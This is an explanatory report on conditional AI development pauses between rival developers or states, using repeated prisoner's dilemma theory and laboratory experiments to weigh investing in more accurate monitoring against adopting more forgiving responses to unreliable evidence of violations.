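# Better monitoring or more forgiving responses when evidence about a rival's AI pause is unreliable

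## What is the choice, and why is evidence about a rival's pause unreliable?

A conditional pause is a commitment by an AI developer or a state to halt or slow some part of AI development for as long as named rivals do the same. Whoever makes this commitment needs some way to tell whether the rivals are keeping theirs, and the evidence will sometimes be wrong. The developer or state can either spend on more accurate monitoring or adopt a response rule that tolerates some apparent violations without ending the pause. Well before anyone proposed pausing AI, economists, biologists and political scientists were studying cooperation between parties who see each other's conduct imperfectly.

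Suppose developers A and B have agreed to stop pretraining new models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A month later, A learns that one of B's largest data centres has been running near full power for a week. A large training job would look like this, but so would a heavy round of safety testing or unusual demand for B's existing products, both of which the agreement permits. A has to decide whether to start training again.

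Real commitments are open to the same doubt. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, meaning how closely AI systems behave as people intend. The delay applies only to pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). An outsider who sees Anthropic's computers busy in December therefore learns very little about whether the company is keeping its commitment.

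A smaller promise in the same announcement is even harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds 14 days hopelessly short. For a monitor, the wording matters more than the length, because the promise depends on the purpose of the research. Engineers could be running the same model on the same chips for safety research, which is allowed, or for capabilities research, which is not. Anthropic made both promises unilaterally, so they don't depend on what a rival does. A conditional pause, however, survives or ends depending on how a rival interprets this kind of evidence.

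### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a signal that B has violated the pause when it has complied. If A acts on one, it ends a pause that was working and gives B a real violation to respond to. A missed violation is a signal of compliance, or no signal at all, when B has broken the pause. A then stays paused, possibly for months, while B gains a lead.

With a given body of evidence, A can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If its analysts treat every spike in electricity use as a sign of cheating, they will miss few violations but raise many false alarms. If they wait for a whistleblower with documents, they will rarely make a false accusation but will miss a good deal of cheating. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is the basic reason to pay for it. Giving the two errors the same rate simplifies matters, because a single number can then describe monitoring. This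 number is its accuracy p, the probability that a signal matches what the rival did. A signal with p = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and one with p = 1 is always right.

Even quite accurate monitoring can produce alarms that are mostly false. If p = 0.9 and a rival breaks the pause in 5% of periods, then 1,000 periods include 50 violations, 45 of which raise an alarm, and 950 periods of compliance, 95 of which also raise an alarm. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about one in three, are true. If A waits another period, and any real violation would continue, a second alarm in a row raises the probability of a violation to 81%.

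That jump makes patience attractive, but it depends on the two errors being independent. In the data-centre case, they probably would not be. If B's safety tests look like a training run this week, they will look like one next week too, so a repeated alarm adds little information and A would need a different kind of evidence.

### The game and its strategies

The standard model here is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this case, cooperating means pausing and defecting means racing. The payoffs below are illustrative.

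| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain to a general audience why a slowdown by one side alone does not work.

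Repeating the game can change a player's best choice, because a player who races today may lose the rival's cooperation tomorrow. The strength of this threat depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance of another round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for making the threat, cooperates first and then copies the rival's last observed action. With the payoffs above and perfect monitoring, a player facing tit-for-tat does best to keep pausing if δ is at least two thirds. Below that, the immediate gain from racing outweighs the expected later loss.

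Two properties of a strategy matter once signals are unreliable. Leniency means not retaliating at the first bad signal. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. A tit-for-tat player is forgiving, since one good signal is enough to bring back cooperation, but has no leniency at all. Two softer variants add some:

- Under tit-for-two-tats, a player defects only after two bad signals in a row.
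- Under generous tit-for-tat, a player follows tit-for-tat but lets each bad signal pass with some fixed probability, say one in three.

Retaliation intensity measures how harsh a player is overall. It is how much less often the player cooperates after a bad signal than after a good one. It is 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat and 67 for a generous version that has a one-in-three chance of cooperating after a bad signal.

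### What one false alarm does

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat. Both pause in the first round, but A receives a false signal that B is racing. Every later signal is correct.

| Round | A's action | B's action | A's signal about B | B's signal about A | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pause | pause | **race (false)** | pause | 3, 3 |
| 2 | race | pause | pause | race | 5, 0 |
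| 3 | pause | race | race | pause | 0, 5 |
| 4 | race | pause | pause | race | 5, 0 |

A retaliates in round 2 for something that never happened. B sees a real violation and retaliates in round 3, by which time A has gone back to pausing. A then retaliates for that, and the cycle continues. Each player is following a rule that looks reasonable from its own side, but they never again pause in the same round. While this continues, they average 2.5 points each per round, down from 3. After four rounds, however, A is slightly ahead, with 13 points against the 12 it would have had without the error, so a party that reacts too quickly may not notice the harm at first.

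Only another mistake can end the alternation. If B fails to notice A racing in round 4, both resume the pause in round 5. If A gets a second false alarm in round 4, both race in round 5 and keep racing until the next error. Over a very long game, with errors equally likely in both directions, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the payoff table's four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round. This average is the same whether errors are common or rare, as long as some occur.

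Greater accuracy delays the first false alarm. With an accuracy of p = 0.95, the first false alarm on either side arrives after about 10 rounds on average, and with p = 0.99 it arrives after about 50. If a round is a month, the pause lasts most of a year at the lower accuracy and about four years at the higher one, which could easily be as long as a pause needs to last.

More forgiving rules change how each side responds to the evidence. If both sides had played tit-for-two-tats, the false alarm in round 1 would have had no effect, because each side would have retaliated only after two alarms in a row. With independent errors at p = 0.95, the chance of two false alarms in any given pair of rounds is 1 in 400. Under generous tit-for-tat, a single false alarm can still set off retaliation, but each side has a chance to forgive whenever its turn comes to retaliate. If that chance is one in three,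 a false alarm leads on average to two rounds of retaliation before both sides are pausing again, barring further errors. Both rules can be exploited, though. For example, a rival who knows that A plays tit-for-two-tats can race every other round without ever meeting a response.

### Errors of action and errors of observation

Noise can enter this game at two points. In an execution error, the rival means to cooperate but defects, for example because a team inside B starts a forbidden training run without management's knowledge. The signal A receives is accurate and the harm is real, since A gets 0 in the payoff table that round instead of the 3 it expected. In an observation error, such as a false alarm about an AI pause, the rival cooperates and A still gets its 3 points, but the signal wrongly shows a defection.

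The sensible response depends on which kind of error occurred. After an execution error, B can find out that it was at fault, apologise, shut down the run and accept one round of retaliation without answering it, which prevents a feud. After an observation error, no one is at fault, so no one can make amends this way. B knows that it complied, so A's sudden return to training looks to B like unprovoked cheating. For A, letting an execution error pass means accepting a real loss, while letting a false alarm pass does A no harm in that round. But when the signal arrives, A cannot tell whether it is a false alarm or evidence of a violation.

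How much of this the two sides can resolve by talking depends partly on who sees the signal. Under public monitoring, both sides see the same signal, such as an inspector's published report, so B knows that an alarm has gone off and can explain itself. Under private monitoring, each side sees only its own signal, as would usually be the case with intelligence about a rival's data centres. Experiments on cooperation differ in the type of error they include, so a result about forgiving accidents may not apply to mistaken accusations.

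### Why the choice is live in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research. They said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, much as in the payoff table above. The statement refers to existing work on monitoring model releases, but it does not mention verification by name or explain how a party should respond to ambiguous evidence.

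Verification became a prominent concern in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing part in building its own successors could outrun people's ability to control it. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and says the difficulties of verifying compliance with the global step need to be taken seriously. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that pacing is needed and promised evaluators the same kind of access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The three steps, as Amodei lists them, set out who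 should monitor and what they should report, but include no rule for how a rival should respond to an ambiguous report.

Elon Musk and other industry leaders also called for a slowdown that month. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the industry's proposals depend on mutual collaboration, and described the levels of international agreement that Amodei had in mind. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei argued that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, the honest side would lose less if its rival cheated on a speed limit than on a complete halt, so it could let more doubtful signals pass. However, the cheater's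 small lead might soon grow if its AI systems were improving themselves.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a November outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Testing by government agencies or licensed third parties would be mandatory, and the plan includes blocking the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards, as Ortutay reported. Most of this concerns the quality of the evidence, but the power to block is a response, and it belongs to a government. Within one country, that could spare companies from having to retaliate against each other. No such authority exists between the United States and China, so each side would have to decide for itself how to respond to a bad signal.

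Amodei does not want a general pause, and the November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal scholar Salib (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to bring about mutual throttling. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. But verifiability is a matter of degree, and even a freeze that both governments had accepted as verifiable would occasionally produce a false alarm. Each government would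 therefore need to decide beforehand how many alarms to let pass.

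## How much leniency does a given level of accuracy allow?

How many alarms a government can safely let pass depends on how tempting cheating is for the rival and how reliably it shows up in the evidence. In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) work out the answer for generous tit-for-tat in a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by g and raises its partner's by 1 + g. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 1 + g and leaves its partner with −g. Unlike in the earlier payoff table, racing raises a developer's payoff by the same amount, g, whatever its rival does, which keeps the algebra short. Monitoring is private, with accuracy p.

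### How much retaliation deters cheating

Suppose A plays generous tit-for-tat and B is deciding whether to pause this round. Pausing costs B g now, but it improves the signal that A is likely to receive. A sees a good signal with probability p if B pauses and 1 − p if B races, a difference of 2p − 1. A good signal in turn makes A more likely to pause next round, by an amount equal to A's retaliation intensity, w. So B's pause today raises the chance that A pauses tomorrow by (2p − 1)w. A's pause would be worth 1 + g to B, and the next round takes place with probability δ. The effect ends there, because A responds only to the latest signal. B does equally well by pausing and by racing when

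g = δ(2p − 1)w(1 + g),

which rearranges to

w(p) = g / [δ(2p − 1)(1 + g)].

Kayaba and colleagues prove that two players using the same generous tit-for-tat strategy are in equilibrium exactly when their retaliation intensity equals w(p). In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If A retaliated less, B would do best to race in every round. If A retaliated more, B would do best to pause in every round, even after bad signals about A, and would then have no selfish reason to retaliate.

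The fraction g/(1 + g) compares what a player gives up by showing restraint with what it gains from the other side's restraint. The larger the fraction, the stronger the temptation to race and the more retaliation it takes to offset it. The continuation probability δ is in the denominator because a threat to retaliate in the next round deters less when that round may not happen. The term 2p − 1 measures how much the signal reveals, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect monitoring. When accuracy falls, B's racing has less effect on the signal A receives, so A has to respond more harshly to each bad signal to leave B with the same expected loss. This makes it hard to make up for poor monitoring with leniency, because deterrence requires the strongest response to a bad signal when p is low and the signal is weakest as evidence.

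The two sides need not be equally lenient. *Behavioral Theory of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Matsushima, 2019) derives the same formula for unequal players. The retaliation A needs depends on B's temptation, B's patience and how well A can observe B, but not on A's own temptation or patience. A developer that opens its data centres to inspectors therefore makes it safe for its rival to forgive more alarms about that developer, which gives the developer a selfish reason to accept inspection.

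### A worked example

In the experiment that Kayaba and colleagues ran, a player who cooperated gave up 10 points and the partner gained 55. This corresponds to g = 2/9, since g/(1 + g) is then 2/11, the same ratio as 10 to 55. The continuation probability was 29/30, so a game lasted 30 rounds on average. Dividing 2/11 by 29/30 gives 0.188, and dividing that by 2p − 1 gives the required retaliation:

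- At p = 0.9, w = 0.188/0.8, or about 0.235. A player who always cooperates after a good signal can let about 76% of bad signals pass.
- At p = 0.7, w = 0.188/0.4, or about 0.47, and the player can let only about 53% pass.

Since w is a difference between two probabilities, it cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when 2p − 1 = 0.188, or when p is about 0.59. At that accuracy, the player has to retaliate after every bad signal, as in ordinary tit-for-tat. At lower accuracy, even retaliating every time is not enough to deter cheating.

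Retaliation at the required level still costs both sides some cooperation, because false alarms continue. Let x be the share of rounds in which each side cooperates over a long game. A player receives a bad signal either because the partner cooperated and the signal was wrong, with probability x(1 − p), or because the partner defected and the signal was right, with probability (1 − x)p. The player defects after a fraction w of these signals, so

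1 − x = w[x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p], and therefore x = (1 − wp) / (1 − w(2p − 1)).

This is 0.788/0.812, or about 97%, at p = 0.9 and 0.671/0.812, or about 83%, at p = 0.7. The shortfall from full cooperation is six times as large at p = 0.7 because compliance triggers false alarms three times as often and the response to each is twice as strong.

The table extends the calculation to other levels of accuracy. The last column shows how much leniency remains if a player gives up more by showing restraint. It uses g = 1, which means that a player who cooperates loses half as much as the partner gains.

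| Accuracy p | Required retaliation w | Bad signals let pass | Long-run cooperation | Bad signals let pass if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 81% | 99.8% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 79% | 98.7% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 76% | 97.1% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 69% | 92.3% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 53% | 82.6% | no equilibrium |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 6% | 53.7% | no equilibrium |

In this game the long-run payoff per round equals the cooperation rate, so the table also shows roughly what better monitoring is worth. Raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 14% of the value of full cooperation in every round, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 3%. The first improvement would justify a large inspection budget, but the second might not. When temptation is stronger (g = 1), the minimum accuracy rises from 0.59 to about 0.76, so monitoring that would support a fairly relaxed pause among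 mildly tempted rivals would support none among strongly tempted ones.

Two sides with 70% accuracy can't be as lenient as they could be at 90% without giving B a reason to race, because a pause would then bring B only half as many points as it gives up by pausing. If both kept following the softer rule, they would cooperate in about 92% of rounds instead of 83%, but B could raise its average from 0.92 points to about 1.02 by racing in every round, at A's expense. The Tokyo students in the experiment retaliated less than the formula requires at 70%, so people don't necessarily follow the equilibrium, but a rival looking for an advantage could have exploited them.

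### Indifference is weak deterrence

Even when A retaliates at exactly the right level, B gains nothing by complying. At p = 0.9, B expects about 0.97 points per round whether it always pauses or always races. A does much worse if B always races, losing an average of about 0.18 points per round.

The retaliation needed to deter B is also sensitive to how likely B thinks another round is. If B privately puts the chance at 0.95 instead of 0.967, the required retaliation rises from 0.235 to 0.239, and a rule set at 0.235 no longer deters B. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines which strategies remain optimal for every sufficiently high continuation probability, so that nobody has to know the exact figure. In the prisoner's dilemma with private signals whose errors are independent, the only equilibrium that meets this standard is to defect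 forever. The paper notes that such robustness is especially desirable when a "player" is really a country or a firm, whose members differ in how patient they are.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, finds a related weakness in the class of equilibria that includes generous tit-for-tat. In these equilibria, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what it thinks the other side has seen. Heller imagines a large population that follows such a strategy until a few newcomers try a slightly different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers who defect whenever doing so doesn't lower their payoff do better than the rest and spread, and players who always defect then displace them. The argument applies only loosely to a pause between two governments, because they are not a large population. Still, a new administration that inherits a pause and sees no disadvantage in breaking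 it is a plausible counterpart to Heller's newcomers.

A can make compliance strictly better for B by retaliating somewhat more than w(p). But if both sides do this, neither has a selfish reason to carry out the retaliation when the time comes, so each has to bind itself in advance, for instance by law or treaty. For parties that can do so, w(p) is best treated as a minimum. The safety margin also reduces cooperation less when monitoring is good. If both sides raise their retaliation by a little over a quarter, long-run cooperation falls by about one percentage point at p = 0.9 (where retaliation rises to 0.3) and about six at p = 0.7 (where it rises to 0.6).

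### When both sides see the same signal

Under public monitoring, the parties can start and stop retaliating together, which avoids the alternating feud that tit-for-tat produces. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) is the classic model of this, applied to a cartel. Each firm has promised to restrict its output but cannot see what the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

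For each firm, the extra profit from producing slightly more than its share has to equal the expected loss from making a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. The firms know that weak demand was the cause, but they go through with the price war because restricting output would stop being worthwhile for any of them if low prices had no consequences. Parties to a pause may likewise have to act on an alarm they are fairly sure is false, since a rule that excused every alarm that had an innocent explanation would not deter cheating.

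Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which any normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a ten-week price war. On average, 40 weeks of restraint are followed by ten of competition, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even if nobody cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, but the model fits that cartel only partly. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, report that Glenn Ellison tested the model on the same cartel in 1994 and found that the punishments looked too weak to deter cheating. He also found evidence of secret price cutting, which the model does not predict.

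Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel of this kind restricts output less than a monopoly would. By giving up some profit in normal times, the firms reduce the temptation to cheat and can make their price wars rarer or shorter. A speed limit on AI development would involve the same trade-off. It would lower g, and therefore the required retaliation, provided the other side's restraint remained nearly as valuable as under a full halt.

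A shared signal is less useful if it doesn't identify the culprit. Cavounidis and colleagues analyze a two-player game in which a good public signal appears 90% of the time when both players cooperate and 80% of the time when either one defects. Because a bad signal doesn't point to either player, the only response available in strict equilibrium hurts both, and the pair falls short of full cooperation however patient they are. Still, each player can strictly prefer to comply, and nobody needs to know the exact probability that the game continues, only that it is high enough. This is a strong reason to choose an inspector's report that both sides can read over a slightly more accurate private source, particularly if the report names the site and its owner.

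### Better signals and their timing

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, shows that when the quality of the signal improves, the set of payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium expands. This result is not limited to particular strategies such as generous tit-for-tat and trigger prices. It uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition of quality, under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, a player with a 90% accurate signal could turn it into a 70% accurate one by reversing it at random a quarter of the time. A better-informed player can always throw information away, so intuitively, having more of it should not reduce what is achievable.

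Kandori's result shows that better outcomes are possible, but it does not establish that players will find them or that the gain exceeds the cost of monitoring. It also assumes that the same game repeats unchanged, whereas an early lead in an AI race may alter everything that follows. Kim and Obara (2023), in *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games*, study games in which the situation changes over time. Using a generalised version of Blackwell's comparison, they again find that, in the limiting case of very patient players, better public monitoring expands the range of outcomes players can achieve.

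Information can become more frequent without becoming more accurate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that would be equivalent if monitoring were perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before accumulated information reaches the players. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but when the rate is already low, the other two changes make cooperation harder.

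Waiting helps because evidence accumulates. Five independent monthly signals, each 70% accurate, point the right way by majority about 84% of the time if the rival behaves the same way throughout. An inspectorate that releases only the combined verdict gives the parties one fairly good signal to act on instead of five poor ones, and so fewer occasions for mistaken retaliation. The inspectorate should also keep the running tally secret, because a rival that could see four clean months would know that it could cheat in the fifth without changing the verdict. This is a reason to be careful about treating each day's satellite image as grounds for a decision, not a reason to collect less data. The drawback is that a real violation can go unanswered for five months, which may be too long if the violator is using AI to speed up its own research.

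### Is there a minimum accuracy?

The 0.59 threshold in the worked example applies to players who respond only to the latest signal, not to those who pool evidence. As Kayaba and colleagues note, Matsushima showed in 2004 that sufficiently patient players can cooperate at any accuracy above a coin toss by using review strategies. They collect signals over many rounds and punish for a long time if too many are bad. With p = 0.59 and a review of 100 rounds, a rival that always complies produces 41 bad signals on average, and one that always cheats produces 59. If errors are independent, a cut-off of about 50 would misjudge either rival only three or four times in a hundred.

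A review strategy works by combining many weak signals into one strong one, though it looks lenient because single alarms go unanswered. It therefore needs a long future and signals with independent errors, and the errors in a data centre's power readings probably would not be independent. A rival can also cheat for the whole review period before anyone responds.

For any given degree of patience, monitoring must still meet a minimum level of accuracy. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023) establishes a limit on incentives that depends on how precise monitoring is and how heavily players discount the future. The limit holds in every equilibrium, with public or private signals, so no response rule can get around it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, similarly find that cooperation is impossible in large groups when the information that monitoring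 can carry about each player is much smaller than the discount rate.

According to the theory, more accurate monitoring reduces the retaliation needed to deter cheating, so parties who improve their monitoring can be more lenient, though leniency does not reduce the accuracy they need. That minimum accuracy depends on how patient the parties are and how tempted they are to cheat. If monitoring is less accurate than that, a party that lets alarms pass is relying on its rival to comply even when the rival would gain by cheating.

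## How well do lenient responses do when actions are noisy?

Theory alone can't settle whether that reliance works, because the answer depends on how other players behave. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory, with moves that sometimes went wrong. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. Defecting left both players' points unchanged. After each round, the game continued with probability δ = 7/8, so games averaged eight rounds. Players then moved on to a new partner. They earned about $22 for a 90-minute session.

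In the four main treatments, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Two control treatments, both at the ratio of 4, had error rates of 1/16 and zero. Players knew the error rate and were told when the computer had reversed one of their own moves. They saw their partner's actual moves without error, but not the moves their partner had intended. Because the errors changed the moves themselves, an accidental defection took real points from the other player.

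### How the researchers identified strategies

A single choice to cooperate is weak evidence of which rule a player is following. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, for instance, prescribe the same moves until the partner defects. The accidents helped distinguish the rules, because they kept producing situations in which the rules prescribe different moves.

Fudenberg and colleagues drew up 20 candidate strategies, partly from earlier theory and partly from what players wrote about their own play after the session. Many wrote that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. The researchers then assumed that each player followed one strategy throughout the last four games and chose the move it prescribed with some probability β. If m of a player's n choices fit strategy s, the probability of that record under s is

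βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The estimate is the mix of strategies and the value of β that together make all the players' records most probable. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that 30 of a player's 32 choices fit tit-for-two-tats, while 26 fit tit-for-tat. The record is then 9⁴, or about 6,600, times as probable under tit-for-two-tats as under tit-for-tat. In the main treatments, the fitted β was between 0.88 and 0.91, so the strategies describe most but not all choices. In tests on simulated players with known strategies, the method recovered the shares fairly closely, but it can miss a strategy that fewer than about 5% of players use. Games of eight rounds are also too short to tell a long punishment from a permanent one.

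Most of the leniency came from players who waited for more than one defection before retaliating, as in tit-for-two-tats, rather than forgiving at random, as in generous tit-for-tat. The previous section's formula for required retaliation is therefore a benchmark for these results but doesn't describe how people played.

### When leniency paid

The table shows play in the last four games of each session, at an error rate of 1/8. "First defections let pass" is how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's defection ended an unbroken run of mutual cooperation. "Returns to cooperation" is how often a player who had started to retaliate cooperated again in the next round.

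| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| First defections let pass | 17% or 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Returns to cooperation | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |
| Players with uncooperative strategies | 43% | 17% | 19% | 23% |

(The paper gives two figures for leniency at the ratio of 1.5, one in the text and one in a table. Both are far below the others.)

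The largest change comes between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where theory puts the boundary. At 1.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. The formula for required retaliation gives the same result. It applies here because a reversed move, like a false signal, weakens the link between what a player intends and what the partner sees. With an accuracy of 7/8, the required retaliation intensity is 1.02 at a ratio of 1.5, slightly more than any player can deliver. It falls to 0.76 at 2, 0.61 at 2.5 and 0.38 at 4.

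At the ratio of 4, this leaves room to let 62% of defections pass, close to the 66% of first defections that players did let pass. At the ratio of 2, there is room for only 24%, yet players let 63% pass. They made up for this by being harsh later, and the researchers estimate that nearly half waited for two or three bad rounds in a row and then defected for the rest of the game. For a pause with modest gains, this suggests a rule of readily excusing the first alarm but imposing a severe penalty if alarms continue.

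Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each strategy against the estimated mix of players to find out which did best. The next table gives the expected points per game for five of them. A player using grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for good. In the three-strike version, the player switches to permanent defection only after three rounds in a row in which either player defects.

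| Strategy | Lenient? | Forgiving? | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | no | no | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | no | no | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Three-strike grim | yes | no | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | yes | yes | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

At the ratio of 1.5, tougher strategies almost always earn more, and tit-for-two-tats earns well under half as much as constant defection. Two developers face this ratio if each gives up two-thirds as much by pausing as it gains from the other's pause. Either developer would do poorly by being lenient, at least when errors are this common.

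At the three higher ratios, the best strategy that anyone played was a lenient one, but its lead depends heavily on which strategy it is compared with. At the ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earns 24% more than grim trigger but only 2% more than tit-for-tat, and at 2.5 it is level with tit-for-tat. Grim trigger does badly because each player's moves go wrong one time in eight. Two cooperators therefore have a 23% chance of an accidental defection in any round, and under grim trigger their cooperation lasts only about four rounds. Either leniency or forgiveness is enough to avoid most of this loss, and having both adds little. A few strategies that begin by defecting, to take advantage of lenient partners, would have done slightly better than the lenient ones, though hardly anyone tried them. The experiment is strong evidence against ending a pause for good at the first sign of a violation, but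 much weaker evidence on whether a party should wait for a second sign before responding at all.

Players' actual earnings fit the simulations. Those whose play looked most like constant defection earned about 0.1 points more per round than everyone else in their treatment at the ratio of 1.5, roughly the same at 2, 0.4 points less at 2.5 and 0.9 points less at 4. Even so, nearly a quarter of players at the ratio of 4 seem to have defected throughout. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players almost never tried cooperating, and that the noise made it hard for them to learn its benefits.

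### What happened when errors became rarer

The control treatments most closely match the choice between accuracy and leniency because they change the error rate while keeping the benefit of cooperation at 8 points and its cost at 2. The last row shows the share of bad signals a player could ignore under the formula for generous tit-for-tat.

| Error rate (ratio of 4) | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
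| Cooperation, all rounds | 59% | 82% | 78% |
| First defections let pass | 66% | 77% | 42% |
| Returns to cooperation | 32% | 47% | 19% |
| Leniency allowed by the formula | 62% | 67% | 71% |

Halving the error rate from 1/8 to 1/16 raised cooperation by 23 percentage points. Removing the remaining errors brought no further gain, and the drop from 82% to 78% is well within chance. In an average game, a pair of players had about two accidents at the higher error rate and one at the lower. Lenient players seem to have been able to tolerate one accident, but not always two. In a pause that lasted many more rounds, even the lower rate would eventually produce a run of accidents, so extra accuracy could keep helping until much closer to 100% than 15/16.

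There are other reasons to be cautious about the flat part of this comparison. The two controls had only 58 and 48 players, all of whom played at the ratio most favourable to cooperation. The players without errors also played fewer games, about eight each compared with ten at the 1/16 error rate, and their first-round cooperation was still rising with experience. In a longer session, they might have cooperated more than the players at 1/16.

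The change in leniency is harder to explain. Players were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, as the theory predicts when actions are a better guide to intentions, although the difference is only marginally significant in players' choices. Fudenberg and colleagues call it surprising, presumably because a defection should look more deliberate when accidents are rarer. But deliberate defections were rarer too. In the first round, 24% of players defected at the higher error rate and 13% at the lower. If those figures describe what players intended, about 31% of the first-round defections that partners saw were accidents in both treatments. Players at the lower error rate would then have had just as much reason to treat a defection as an accident, and less to fear if they were wrong.

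Without errors, everybody knew that every defection was deliberate, and leniency fell to 42%. The formula does not capture this at all, because it includes only what deters the other side and not whether a defection deserves a response, and most people apparently care about both. Better monitoring may make the officials of a party to a pause less patient, since an alarm from a system they trust is harder to excuse.

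In a follow-up experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), *It's the thought that counts*, kept the accidents but let each player see what the partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to the intention. The accidents were as frequent and as harmful as before, so most of the lost cooperation in the original game must have come from not knowing whether a defection was intended. A rival that could prove a forbidden training run was unauthorised might therefore save a pause that neither patience nor better satellite images could, for instance by opening its internal records.

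Stating one's intentions is less reliable than leniency. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players in a similar noisy game could announce the move they intended but were not bound to make it. Most messages were honest, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when its returns were high, which is also when leniency helped, and reduced it when returns were low.

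### What the experiment leaves open

Fudenberg and colleagues set the payoffs and error rates but let players choose their own strategies, so lenient players may have differed from strict ones in other ways, such as how well they understood the game. The simulations avoid part of this problem because a strategy's score does not depend on who chose it. But they hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, and at the three higher ratios about 60% of the simulated opponents were themselves lenient. They can't show what would happen if one side adopted a lenient rule, announced it, and gave its rival time to adjust.

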